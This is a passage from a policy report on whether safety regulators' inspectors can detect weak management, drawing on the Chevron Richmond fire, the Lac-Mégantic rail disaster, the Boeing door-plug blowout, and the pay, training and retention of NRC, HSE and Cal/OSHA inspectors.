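| 1976 to 2002 | 0.106 | 0.004 | 21 |
| 2002 to 2012 | 0.184 | 0.018 | less than 5 |

An inspector who applied the average rate for the first 26 years would have concluded that the pipe was safe until about 2023. At the rate that followed, the pipe reached the alert level around the time of the 2007 shutdown.

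In 2006 a corrosion engineer had reasons to distrust the earlier rate, although nobody could have known the later one. In 1991 Chevron had taken out of service the equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive sulfur compound, before it reached the pipe. Between 1992 and 2002 the temperature of the oil entering the line rose from 625°F to 680°F. The refinery was also buying crude with more sulfur, including a 32 percent rise in one year in the late 1990s. Each of these changes speeds up sulfidation, so the average rate for the whole period understated how fast the pipe was thinning by the end of it.

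A corrosion specialist who saw the file would therefore probably have objected, as Chevron's own specialists did. It is less certain that an outside specialist would have seen the 2002 reading, which was in the notes. The best chance of finding it would have been to interview the inspector who took it. It is even more doubtful that Chevron would then have replaced the pipe, because the regulator had no legal power to make it do so on those grounds.

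In 2011, Contra Costa County engineers used a checklist to audit how Chevron had considered inherently safer designs in the 2009 hazard analysis. One item was whether the company used corrosion-resistant material. Chevron answered that its pipes had conservatively thick walls and an appropriate allowance for corrosion, but did not discuss better steel. The county concluded that Chevron's analyses followed county guidelines. The CSB called Chevron's analysis a "check-the-box" exercise and thought that the county, by approving it, had told the company it was good enough.

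In fairness to the county, its inspectors were enforcing the City of Richmond's ordinance by agreement with the city. The ordinance required Chevron to "consider" inherently safer systems during a hazard analysis, and Chevron could say that it had. The county had plenty of engineering knowledge, but its inspectors seem to have checked whether Chevron's answer met the guidelines, when it would have been useful to check whether the answer was true of that pipe.

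### Whether specialists share the industry's assumptions

The obvious way to find inspectors who can make such a challenge is to hire from the industry. One objection is that they will bring the industry's assumptions. An engineer who spent twenty years planning refinery shutdowns might think it normal to refuse work that no data supports, and would then have agreed with Chevron's planners.

Such assumptions also reach regulators through technical standards. OSHA's refinery programme defined good engineering practice by established codes, standards, technical reports and recommended practices, many of which the industry writes. Chevron led the work on the 2009 industry guidance on sulfidation, which didn't require companies to inspect every component of vulnerable piping. An inspector who expected no more than the guidance required would not have faulted Chevron for failing to inspect every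 component.

Yet the people who warned about the pipe were also industry specialists, and some of Chevron's experts had helped to write that guidance. They lacked influence because they worked for a separate technology company within Chevron that had no authority over the refineries, and because no senior manager at Richmond was responsible for carrying out their recommendations. Regulators who refused to hire from the industry would turn away people like them as well as people like the planners.

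OSHA's 1992 rule for team leaders accepted experience investigating accidents as a qualification. Someone who has taken apart a burst pipe and read the files on it has seen the industry's assumptions fail. But few investigators are available, and they may look too hard for a repeat of the last accident.

The usual reply is to send a mixed team, as Britain's regulator did at refineries. At Richmond, a mechanical engineer could have questioned the thickness readings while a human factors specialist asked who had the power to overrule the planners. An engineer who examined only the pipe might not have discovered that employees could ask the unit's manager for an exception to the planning rules, and that the staff who wanted the pipe replaced never did.

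This reply is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and experience rather than on trials that compare mixed teams with single specialists. Chevron's history is also a reason not to rely on variety alone. Its planning team included an inspector, a design engineer, a process engineer, and representatives of operations, maintenance and capital projects, but they all applied the same criteria, and before both shutdowns they refused to replace the section. The Board's list of the team's members includes no corrosion specialist.

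A mixed team is more likely to help if some members have never worked under the industry's rules and feel free to ask basic questions. One of them could request a list of the work that managers refused before the last shutdown, then ask the people who proposed it whether they still disagree with the refusal. At Richmond, the list would have included the same pipe in both 2007 and 2011. Chevron has since followed a CSB recommendation to develop an auditable process for resolving such disputes, which lets employees seek further review. The CSB accepted Chevron's response in September 2017. An inspector can now ask for those records, but still needs a colleague who can judge whether a refusal was safe.

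## Whether inspectors find weak management before an accident

The Chevron fire is a poor test of whether inspectors can judge management, because none of them had closely examined the crucial decision before the pipe burst. A better test is an accident at a company whose safety management system a regulator had already audited, and there are well-documented examples from a Canadian railway and Boeing. The railway's auditors were not misled by good paperwork, which suggests that outsiders can judge management, but the accident still happened.

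### A railway that never used its manual

One evening in July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a 4,700-foot train of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and left for a hotel. He had set seven hand brakes, too few to hold the train without the locomotives' air brakes. The lead locomotive then caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, and air slowly leaked out of the brakes. The train rolled 7.2 miles downhill and derailed at 65 mph in the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the burning oil killed 47 people.

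The railway was the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic (MMA). Its regulator was Transport Canada, the federal transport department, which has required railways to run safety management systems since 2001. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate railways. The TSB's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes what the department knew about MMA.

MMA submitted its safety documents in 2002. Transport Canada's auditors found gaps in them the following January, including an incomplete procedure for internal audits, and MMA sent a revised version in September 2003. The department didn't audit how the railway used its system until March 2010. The auditors then interviewed 14 employees and managers, and none had ever seen the manual. Nobody had translated it into French. MMA said it had been waiting for the department to approve the revised version,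 and the auditors told it that the department doesn't approve these systems.

The auditors found very clear evidence of weak management more than three years before the disaster, and they needed no engineering knowledge to find it.

MMA promised to put the whole system into use by the end of October 2010 and to audit itself by the end of August 2011. The lead auditor read this plan, but nobody checked whether MMA had carried it out. In October 2012 the department ordered another audit, after learning from the media that an MMA train had blocked a crossing for a long time. The second audit covered only how MMA recorded and reported accidents, so the auditors didn't check the findings from 2010. By the time of the runaway accident, MMA had never audited its own system.

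Transport Canada's ordinary inspectors had also seen MMA leave equipment badly secured, the practice that led to the disaster. They inspected MMA's operations, equipment, track and crossings about 170 times between January 2009 and June 2013. In May 2009 they cited the railway for failing to secure its equipment, and noted that the problem went back to 2005, when MMA had left badly secured cars at Nantes. In October 2011 they found 26 cars without proper hand brakes in a yard at Sherbrooke. In May 2012 they found that a crew had left equipment without testing whether the hand brakes would hold it, a test that the engineer at Nantes did not do properly before the disaster.

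MMA normally corrected the faults inspectors found, but inspectors then found similar ones on later visits. Transport Canada's Quebec office never made MMA work out why its crews kept failing to secure trains.

### Why the findings changed so little

MMA clearly had enough ordinary inspections, but system audits were much rarer. The Quebec office was responsible for auditing four regional railways. In 12 years it completed three audits of whether their systems worked, and each covered only part of a system. Its staff believed they had too few people for regular, full audits.

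The inspectors' skill also mattered. Ten of the office's 12 inspectors had taken a newer auditing course, but only two had trained to lead an audit team, and some felt unprepared even after the courses. Still, the auditors who visited MMA in 2010, before the newer course began, found that the company wasn't using its safety management system.

The Quebec office's failure to follow up did more damage. It had no procedure for checking that a railway had done what it promised. Many inspectors also thought system audits were a waste of effort, because they believed they could do little about a railway that ignored its own system. Under Transport Canada's enforcement policy, the department could prosecute a railway for breaking the regulations but not for deficiencies in the system it had implemented, though the minister could issue an order if the deficiencies were serious.

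For comparison, the TSB reviewed audits by two other regional offices working under the same law. New Brunswick Southern Railway had seven audits between 2004 and 2013, after an initial check of its documents. The auditors monitored whether the railway carried out its plans, and in later audits they returned to earlier findings. So the law allowed proper follow-up, although the comparison doesn't show whether the audits made that railway safer.

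The Ontario office found weak management at a company called Rail America but couldn't get it corrected. In 2002 it found that the company had no process for assessing risks or for auditing its own system. Audits in 2005, 2006 and 2011 found that the company still wasn't doing either. In 2007 the office began preparing a ministerial order to make Rail America follow its own procedures. It gave up five years later, having concluded that it had the legal power to make a railway develop adequate procedures but not to make it follow them.

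There is less reason to blame a lack of independence. Inspectors repeatedly cited MMA, and none of the 18 causes and contributing factors that the TSB listed was a conflict of interest. However, Transport Canada hires its inspectors mainly from the railways, and Canada's auditor general criticised it for checking inspectors for conflicts of interest only when it hired them.

According to Carrier Management (2014), Wendy Tadros, who chaired the TSB, said the department had focused on whether railways had safety management systems and not on how they used them. This describes most of the Quebec office's work, but not the 2010 audit. The TSB's *Release of Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* (2014) called for audits deep and frequent enough to show that railways' systems work and that companies correct the problems found.

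### More audits, but no test of whether the systems work

The auditor general examined Transport Canada's oversight of railways in 2013 and 2021. The earlier figures below come from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *PACP Committee Report*, and the later figures from the Auditor General of Canada's *Independent Auditor's Report*.

| | 2013 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Railways the department oversaw | 31 | 75 |
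| Inspections in a year | more than 20,000 | 40,530 |
| Audits of safety management systems | 14 in three years | 19 in one year |
| Did the department assess whether the systems worked? | no | no |

In 2009 the department calculated that it needed 20 auditors to audit each of the 31 railways once every three years. At the time of the 2013 audit it had 10 qualified auditors. In three years it completed or nearly completed 14 audits, 26 percent of its own minimum. It had half the auditors it needed but did only about a quarter of the audits, so the shortage of auditors explains only part of the shortfall. The department's most senior official told the committee that the cause was staff management, not the budget.

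By 2020 the department had largely solved the problem of coverage, reporting that it had audited every railway at least once in the four years to March. Its follow-up was also much better. The auditor general's staff sampled 66 inspections that required a railway to act, and in 61 the department had confirmed that the railway had done so. They also sampled 24 system audits. The department had confirmed that the railways had fixed everything in 10, was still checking 7, and was still assessing the railways' plans in the other 7.

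Yet the audits tested only whether a railway's system complied with the regulations. Auditors used the standard checklist in 6 of the 24 audits, which made it hard to tell whether they judged railways in the same way. The department also ignored the results of system audits when it planned its inspections. If auditors found that a railway couldn't show it had trained its staff, that finding would not affect where inspectors went next. The Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* rated progress unsatisfactory both in using audit results to plan inspections and in assessing whether the systems worked.

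Transport Canada also couldn't show that its oversight had made railways safer. There were 1,245 rail accidents in 2019, 17 percent more than the average for the previous ten years, but rail traffic had also grown. The Auditor General of Canada accepted that measuring the effect of oversight is complex, because new technology and the work of local road authorities also change the number of accidents. Transport Canada promised to begin auditing effectiveness by December 2021.

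The auditor general's 2013 audit is good evidence that Canada's regulator did too few audits, but it doesn't show how many weak railways better auditors would have found. Michael Ferguson, then the auditor general, told members of parliament that he had examined the department's methods and hadn't assessed whether the railways' safety management systems were working, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

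### Three hundred audits of Boeing

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a three-month-old Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an exit. The four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reports in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that workers had opened the plug at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, so that others could repair rivets. Nobody filled in the required record, so no quality inspector checked the plug after workers closed it.

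The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, had audited the company's suppliers and its 737 and 787 factories more than 300 times in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when the FAA's own rules required at least 54 audits. These figures come from *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Transportation.

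Boeing's final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes, so the FAA's 300 audits in three years would have covered only about 5 percent of them even if each had examined a different one. The FAA had no good method of choosing which processes to audit. Inspectors decided from their own experience and from what was happening on the factory floor that day. A senior FAA official said that new inspectors often had narrow experience and picked the areas they already knew. Inspectors rarely came outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing does some tasks only at other times. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts at its 787 assembly plant produced the most rework, but the FAA's inspectors didn't ask for it when they rated the plant's risks.

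The FAA also kept no record when an inspector audited a process and found it satisfactory. It knew the number of failures but not the number of checks, so it couldn't calculate how often a process failed.

At the 737 factory, inspectors recorded 107 breaches of the rules on inspection and testing over the three years. They had to classify each one as isolated or systemic, and classified only 3 as systemic. One of the "isolated" breaches was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft it built. In February 2023 an inspector found five breaches in handling and storage during a single audit and called all five isolated. Boeing corrected them immediately, but because of that classification, the FAA didn't require it to find their causes.

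The classification matters because a systemic breach is evidence about management. An inspector who finds a misplaced tool can have it put away, or can ask why the factory keeps losing track of its tools. The FAA's definitions gave inspectors little help in deciding when to look for such a cause. The DOT Office of Inspector General called the definitions vague and circular, and inspectors couldn't easily use the FAA's database to check whether similar breaches had happened before. The inspectors at MMA had similarly treated badly secured trains as separate faults.

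When Boeing did look for causes, the FAA sometimes accepted answers that explained very little. Boeing blamed repeated breaches at one supplier on an "institutionalized inertia" in the way people thought about the work. FAA inspectors accepted this explanation at least three times. The corrective actions they approved changed how the supplier inspected parts but did not address how its people thought.

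The FAA audited Boeing's safety management system itself only once, in June 2021, six months after Boeing had put it into use. The auditors suggested improvements but found no breaches. They missed that Boeing kept the results of its factory quality checks out of the system, which meant the system could do little about faulty production. This is the best example in the two cases of auditors missing a weakness in management, although their only audit came early. The NTSB later concluded that in the two years before the accident the system was inadequate and lacked formal FAA oversight.

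The FAA failed because it chose badly what to examine and rarely connected one finding with another, not because it did too few audits. Lack of skill contributed to both problems. The FAA would still need many more inspectors to cover a large share of Boeing's processes.

The effect of inspectors' independence is harder to judge. The FAA lets some Boeing employees carry out inspections on its behalf. It was slow to deal with complaints that Boeing had put pressure on them, and had closed only 14 of 34, after an average of 335 days. But since November 2019 only FAA employees had been able to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs, so an official independent of Boeing approved the aircraft with the missing bolts.

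Michigan Public (2025) reported that after the accident the FAA capped production at Renton at 38 aircraft a month and said it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing. The agency also accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. Its inspectors will soon have more systems to judge, because other American aircraft manufacturers must be operating safety management systems by May 2027.

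### Whether findings predict later failures

The Boeing audit includes one of the few direct comparisons between what officials believed about a company and what their inspections showed. In August 2023, after more than 900 final inspections of aircraft, FAA officials asked to return this work to Boeing's employees. The official who drafted the request had seen a "steady improvement" in quality. The inspector general's staff fitted a trend line to that official's data for the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or by nearly three problems over the period. The trend was very unlikely to be due to chance.

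More problems per inspection might mean that Boeing's aircraft were getting worse or that inspectors were getting better at spotting faults, and the data don't show which. But five months before the accident, the inspection results did not support the official's impression. A regulator may therefore gain as much from analysing its inspectors' findings properly as from hiring more inspectors.

The same audit contains a little evidence that a simple check can predict manufacturing errors. When a factory starts making a part, it should measure an early example against the design and repeat this until every measurement passes. Only one of the seven sections of Boeing's 787 fuselage had ever passed in full, and it was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier had failed 56 percent of the measurements on one attempt and 99 percent on another. Rework on the aircraft cost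 more than $5.8 billion. The FAA manager in charge hadn't known that the inspections were incomplete.

An official who asked for seven documents would have learned which sections to worry about. But with only seven sections, the one that passed would also be the one without errors one time in seven by chance, so this result is promising but not proof.

Inspectors may become less effective as they grow familiar with a plant. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls. They found that recalls were more likely after the same investigator had visited a plant repeatedly, and attributed this to complacency. But the pattern could have other causes, such as FDA managers sending the same investigator back to plants they are worried about. If complacency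 is the cause, regulators should rotate inspectors, although each new inspector would have to learn the plant. The finding also may not apply to accidents such as explosions, which are a different kind of failure from recalls.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel found that randomly assigned OSHA inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 percent, which also suggests that inspectors see something useful. However, the study doesn't show whether they found weak management or just unguarded machines. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae are more sceptical about audits, but they studied how audits fail using accident investigations, which include few audits that succeeded.

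There is little good evidence on whether two inspectors would reach the same verdict on the same company. The FAA's classifications and Canada's unused checklists suggest they often wouldn't. But those inspectors were looking at different facts, so their results can't be used to measure how much inspectors would disagree about the same facts.

### Why accident reports make inspectors look worse than they are

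Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the deficiencies behind the door-plug accident "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". Before the accident, the FAA had nearly 1,100 cases of Boeing breaking the rules over three years, 63 percent of them reported by Boeing itself. After the accident, investigators knew which aircraft to examine and which record was missing, so they could work backwards. An FAA inspector in 2023 would have had to choose among all those cases without knowing which one would matter.

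Accident reports also leave out most companies. Suppose an authority inspects 1,000 sites, of which 100 have weak management. Over ten years, a weak site has a 1 in 10 chance of a serious accident and a well-run site has a 1 in 100 chance. The inspectors flag 80 of the 100 weak sites and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 well-run ones.

| Invented example | Sites | Accidents in ten years if nobody acts | Accidents if flagged sites become well run |
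|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by inspectors | 170 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Passed by inspectors | 830 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

If nobody acts on the inspectors' findings, more than half of the 19 accidents happen at sites they passed, even though a flagged site is over four times as likely to have one. If the flagged sites improve, the total falls to about 12, so the inspectors would have prevented more than a third of the accidents. But 86 percent of the remaining accidents are at sites that passed, and someone who read only the accident reports would wrongly conclude that the inspectors were nearly useless.

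Most accidents at sites that passed inspection would happen at well-run companies that were unlucky. Investigators would still find faults there, because every large company has some incomplete records and late training.

Judgements that inspectors wrote down before an accident are better evidence, because hindsight can't have influenced them. In each of the five years before the Lac-Mégantic accident, Transport Canada's operations inspectors in Quebec ranked two of MMA's lines second or third riskiest of the 27 stretches of railway they assessed. But one disaster can't show that the rankings were accurate, since other lines also ranked near the top and had no such accident.

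### Warnings that may have worked

If inspectors find weak management and the company improves, there is usually no accident to investigate. There are some records of interventions, but it is hard to tell what they prevented.

In April 2006, Transport Canada's inspectors found worn rails, bad joints and too few sound ties on more than 60 miles of MMA's track. They also found that some of MMA's own track inspectors had incomplete training. The department ordered trains there to run at no more than 10 mph, and MMA had to repair the track in stages to get the restriction lifted. Many speed limits were still in force in 2013. The order may well have prevented derailments. The inspectors had found a management problem as well as a physical one, but the order dealt with the track, and they continued to find poor training at MMA until the disaster.

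European authorities banned 67 Seveso sites from operating because of serious deficiencies, which is stronger evidence that inspectors act before an accident. But nobody knows how many of those sites would otherwise have had a fire or a major leak, and some of the deficiencies may have been in equipment rather than management.

These examples, like the 2010 audit of MMA, show that inspectors sometimes recognise serious weaknesses before an accident, but they can't tell us how often this happens or how many sound companies inspectors criticise by mistake.

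### A study that would measure detection

To find out whether inspectors spot weak management before an accident, a regulator would have to record their judgements of every site in a group before anyone knew the outcome, including sites that never have an accident. Each site could receive three ratings of its management: one from a person who only read the documents, one from a generalist who visited the plant, and one from a team of specialists who worked through some of its engineering decisions. None of them would see the others' ratings. Researchers would keep the ratings sealed for a few years, then compare them with what had happened at each site.

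A study of whether inspectors' ratings predict accidents would need to count leaks and other serious failures of control, because disasters are too rare. Companies vary in how honestly they report these failures, so the regulator would have to check the reports against maintenance records. If 10 percent of well-rated sites and 20 percent of badly rated ones had a significant leak during the study, researchers would need about 200 sites in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The Netherlands alone has almost enough sites, since Dutch authorities already inspect nearly 400 Seveso companies a year.

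Inspectors would have an ethical duty to report any immediate danger. The company would then fix it, and the rating would look like a false alarm. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording every intervention and analysing those sites separately. They could also send a second specialist team to a random sample of sites, to measure how often the two teams agree.

If the specialists' ratings predicted leaks much better than the generalists', governments would have good reason to pay for specialists. If a person reading documents did just as well, governments could save most of that money. If none of the ratings predicted leaks, the critics of auditing would be right, at least about how inspectors work now.

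## What it takes to hire, train and keep expert inspectors

A government that wants inspectors who can argue with a company's engineers has to pay and train those inspectors and keep companies from hiring them away. Even a recruit who already knows reactors or refineries needs about two years to become an inspector. The American nuclear regulator is the best example of a government paying for all of this, but it has lost experienced staff quickly since 2025.

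### How the nuclear regulator trains an inspector

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. According to a 2014 description by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, new NRC inspectors need a degree in engineering or a relevant science and spend about two years on courses, assessments and simulations. The NRC's training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, has simulators that replicate real plants' control rooms, because inspectors have to understand the equipment operators use. Trainees usually finish with an oral examination, in which a panel tests whether they can apply what they have learned to real situations.

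The NRC also stations resident inspectors at the plants, and some American lawmakers want to do the same at AI companies. In 2024 it had 119 residents at 57 locations, according to the NRC's *Benchmarking*. Residents can watch a process while it is running, whereas the food inspectors found fish-processing lines idle on half of their visits.

Many of the NRC's technical staff earned salaries at the top of the main federal pay scale, where pay in Washington ran from $123,758 to $155,500 in 2012. The agency now pays extra to fill its resident posts. When it advertised for senior resident inspectors in New Jersey and Minnesota in spring 2026, it offered special pay rates, a possible retention payment of 15 percent of salary each year, and a one-off relocation payment of 15 or 30 percent.

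Long training makes it expensive to lose people. To keep a steady number of qualified inspectors, a regulator needs:

trainees at any time = qualified inspectors × share who leave each year × years of training

If a regulator has 100 qualified inspectors, training takes two years and 5 percent of inspectors leave each year, it needs 10 people in training at any time to replace them. If 13 percent leave, it needs 26. The regulator pays all these trainees before they can inspect alone, and qualified inspectors have to spend time teaching them.

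The regulator also has to know who is qualified. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) checked 148 staff whose jobs required a specific qualification. The agency's main systems had records for 85, and managers produced records for 15 more. Another 41 were still in training, and nobody could find records for the remaining 7. Those 7 may well have been qualified, since they had years of experience. But in 2023 the inspector general found resident inspectors in one region checking spent fuel stores without the proper qualification. The NRC had earlier cut many of the coordinators who tracked training. By May 2026 it said it had brought all its qualification records together.

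### Losing a sixth of the staff

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (December 2024) found the agency effective at keeping staff with critical skills. Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, 510 permanent employees left and 59 joined, according to the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). The agency lost about one in six of its roughly 2,960 staff over that period, or 13 percent a year. These figures cover all occupations, from lawyers to licensing engineers, so inspectors may have left at a different rate.

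Two-thirds of the 510 people who left retired, and 112 took the government's offer of deferred resignation, so pay was probably not the main cause. A federal hiring freeze, with exemptions for critical posts, stopped the NRC from replacing most of them until January 2026. Many senior leaders retired or moved to industry, which Jennifer Golder, the head of personnel, said had created a "knowledge vacuum".

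The NRC is hiring again. By late April another 56 people were due to start, and in May a commissioner told senators that the agency wanted about 80 more. If they all join and the two figures don't overlap, the NRC will have replaced about 195 of the 510. Any new inspectors among them won't be fully qualified until about 2028.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is reducing its inspection work. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the agency dropped 5 of the 13 procedures that resident inspectors follow and moved their most important parts into other procedures. Inspectors had found few problems using those five. Total inspection hours will fall, but residents will spend some of the time they save helping with engineering inspections. FedScoop reported that the proposed 2027 budget would cut the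 agency's funding by 8.1 percent and its workforce by 196 full-time staff.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the cuts at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026). He said the agency wanted to "do less with less" by dropping work that adds little to safety. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, said that having fewer staff and a growing workload was unsustainable. Dropping checks is sensible if they were useless, and advocates of expert inspection would want residents moved to engineering work. But a check may find few problems because operators expect it. The NRC could test Nieh's claim by restoring the old procedures at a few randomly chosen plants and comparing what inspectors find there with what they find at other plants.

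### What Britain pays

Britain's HSE recruits engineers from industry and retrains them. Its advertisements for process safety specialists mention training during the first two years, so even an experienced engineer takes about as long to train as an NRC recruit.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published HSE's pay for 2011 and 2012 in dollars. The table converts these figures back to pounds at the Board's exchange rate and compares them with the pay in recent HSE advertisements, *HM Specialist Inspector* (2025) for onshore sites and *Specialist Inspector* for offshore ones.

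| Specialist inspectors | Pay in 2011–12 | Recently advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore | £56,000 to £66,800 | £52,563 to £64,890 |
| Offshore (second-highest grade in 2011–12) | £75,900 to £85,900 | £73,335 to £77,003, plus up to £10,000 |

The grades may not match exactly, but advertised pay has hardly changed in more than a decade, before adjusting for inflation. Offshore specialists still earn much more than onshore ones because HSE has to compete with oil companies for them. The extra £10,000 is a market supplement, which lets HSE pay more for a scarce skill without raising everyone's salary. HSE reviews the supplement every year, and it doesn't count towards pensions.

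HSE has kept a substantial technical staff on this pay. Its Energy Division employs around 140 engineers and scientists, according to HSE's *Offshore Process Engineering*, though they also cover pipelines, mines, diving and renewable energy. HSE seems to have difficulty finding some specialists. In September 2025 it asked recruitment agencies to put forward candidates for four posts inspecting electrical, control and cyber security systems, at no more than £73,500 each (HSE's *HM Specialist Inspector* tender). A vacancy rate would be much better evidence of this difficulty.

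### California's pay recommendation

After the Richmond fire, California charged refineries a fee and used it to expand its process safety unit from 10 posts to 26 and pay for 11 weeks of advanced training for refinery inspectors, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Agency Releases Status Report on PSM Oversight* (2015). Inspections also became much more thorough. Before 2012, a single investigator typically spent about 80 hours on a planned refinery inspection. ISHN's *Cal/OSHA OKs tough new refinery safety regulation* reported that teams of four or five were now spending over 2,000 hours on each of four planned inspections a year, and another 900 hours on each of four inspections during maintenance shutdowns.

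Keeping expert inspectors depended partly on pay. In 2012 Cal/OSHA's process safety inspectors earned $100,536 on average, 46 percent less than the $187,630 that Chevron paid the refinery staff who dealt with them. Contra Costa County's engineers earned 48 percent less than those staff. In November 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that California pay enough to attract and keep skilled inspectors, and periodically compare its salaries with those at refineries.

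The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records the state's replies. In 2016 California reported a top salary of $106,968, or $143,337 with benefits. In December 2021 it sent a market survey in which the average chemical engineer in the petroleum industry earned $138,280 and a refinery inspector earned $124,512. It argued that the state's benefits were better, with a more generous pension and medical cover for retired inspectors' spouses. The Board decided this pay was competitive and closed the recommendation in April 2022 as "Acceptable Action".

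On these figures, the pay gap shrank from 46 percent to 10 percent, but more than half of that improvement came from changing who the inspectors were compared with. The 2012 figure used the pay of professionals who faced inspectors at Chevron's refinery, while the 2021 figure used the pay of an average chemical engineer in the industry. Measured against the 2012 refinery salary, ignoring nine years of raises at refineries, the gap in 2021 was still 34 percent. Better benefits make up some of this, but the average engineer's pay is a poor guide to what it would cost to hire someone who could challenge Chevron's planners.

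Two and a half years after the Board closed the recommendation, the refinery unit had 2 inspectors and 8 vacancies, according to *Cal/OSHA Field Compliance Inspector Vacancies* (Brown, 2025), which draws on the state's staffing charts. At 1,000 hours each a year, two inspectors could complete one 2,000-hour inspection a year, so they would need 14 years to inspect 14 refineries.

The refinery unit's vacancy rate was 80 percent, nearly twice the 43 percent for all of Cal/OSHA's field inspectors. Refineries paid for the unit, so a shortage of money for posts is unlikely to explain the vacancies. Low pay and rules on starting salaries may be part of the reason. In June 2026 the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Senior Safety Engineer (Industrial)* advertised a more senior job in another unit at $11,427 to $14,298 a month, but people new to state employment had to start at the minimum.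 If the refinery unit applies the same rule, an engineer with twenty years at a refinery would start at the bottom of the scale.

It is unclear how far Cal/OSHA's staffing has recovered. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) found that 32 percent of all the agency's posts were vacant in fiscal 2023–24. Nearly all of the 24 managers the auditor interviewed said they would have inspected more often and more thoroughly with enough staff. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state replied that vacancies had fallen to 12 percent in 2025, but the auditor hadn't seen current data to support this. According to ISHN's *What happened to Cal/OSHA*, Brown counted 95 field inspector posts, about a third, still vacant in January 2026. Both figures may be right, since the state's covers the whole agency and Brown's covers only field inspectors.

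### Whether fees make a regulator dependent

Fees are attractive because they don't compete with schools and hospitals for tax money. As of 2014, American law required the NRC to recover at least 90 percent of its budget from licensing and inspection fees. HSE recovered about 40 percent of its costs, mainly from the nuclear, offshore and chemical industries.

But fees give only partial protection. Congress must approve the NRC's budget, and the federal hiring freeze applied to the agency even though the industry paid most of its costs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked California to guarantee lasting funds for a competent refinery regulator. The Board closed that request in July 2021 as part of a wider recommendation, and its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* does not assess the funding.

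A regulator whose fees are set by law is less likely to go easy on the companies that pay it than an auditor they hire, because they can't punish a strict inspector by refusing to pay. Companies are more likely to press lawmakers for a cheaper regulator. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chair, Shelley Moore Capito, welcomed the NRC's smaller budget partly because it would lower industry's costs. The fees may not have caused the cuts, though, because the administration was also shrinking tax-funded agencies, including OSHA. The committee's senior Democrat, Sheldon Whitehouse, was more worried about interference from the White House and the Department of Energy.

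### Hiring from industry

California told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that its process safety unit had recruited people with more than 18 years of refinery experience. These recruits know where to look for hidden problems in a refinery, but some may have former colleagues at the refineries they inspect, or investments in them.

Investments are the easiest conflict of interest to control. NRC resident inspectors have to disclose their finances and may not own certain securities. These rules still need enforcement, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported on employees who had broken them.

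Inspectors' hopes of a future industry job are harder to regulate. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission official who expects to move to a reactor company has a reason to avoid offending it, though companies may also want to hire someone with a reputation for rigour. There is little evidence on whether either motive changes what inspectors find. Transport Canada's inspectors came mainly from railways but still cited the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway repeatedly. A regulator could learn more by sending inspectors with and without industry careers to similar sites and comparing their findings.

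If regulators refused to hire from industry, they would have few experienced candidates. It seems better to hire people from industry, keep them off work involving their former employers for some years, and pay them enough that they don't need to go back.

### Moving inspectors between plants

Inspectors may develop ties to the plants they inspect. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees. In December 2022 it limited them to seven years at one plant (NRC, 2022), and by spring 2026 the limit was ten. With 119 resident inspectors, a seven-year limit requires at least 17 moves a year on average, and a ten-year limit at least 12. The agency may have to make a relocation payment for each move, and the new inspector has to learn the plant.

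Ball, Siemsen and Shah's study of medical-device plants supports rotation, since recalls were more likely after repeated visits by the same investigator. But when the NRC compared itself with other agencies, it found that none of them was concerned about objectivity. In 2022 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose residents had served tours of three to five years, removed the limit on tour length because it thought keeping the posts filled mattered more. Several of its residents had left the agency at the end of their tours, usually because they didn't want to move back to Washington.

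Letting inspectors stay at one site instead of rotating them doesn't by itself solve a shortage. Most of the Department of Energy's site representatives stay at one facility for their whole careers, yet the department has struggled to fill the posts and has hired contractors to do some of the work.

These agencies' lack of concern about bias is weak evidence, because an agency that never measures it has little reason to worry about it. The medical-device study at least measured what happened after repeated visits. A regulator could get much of the benefit of both approaches by keeping a resident inspector who knows the plant and regularly sending others who are unfamiliar with it.

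### The price of one team

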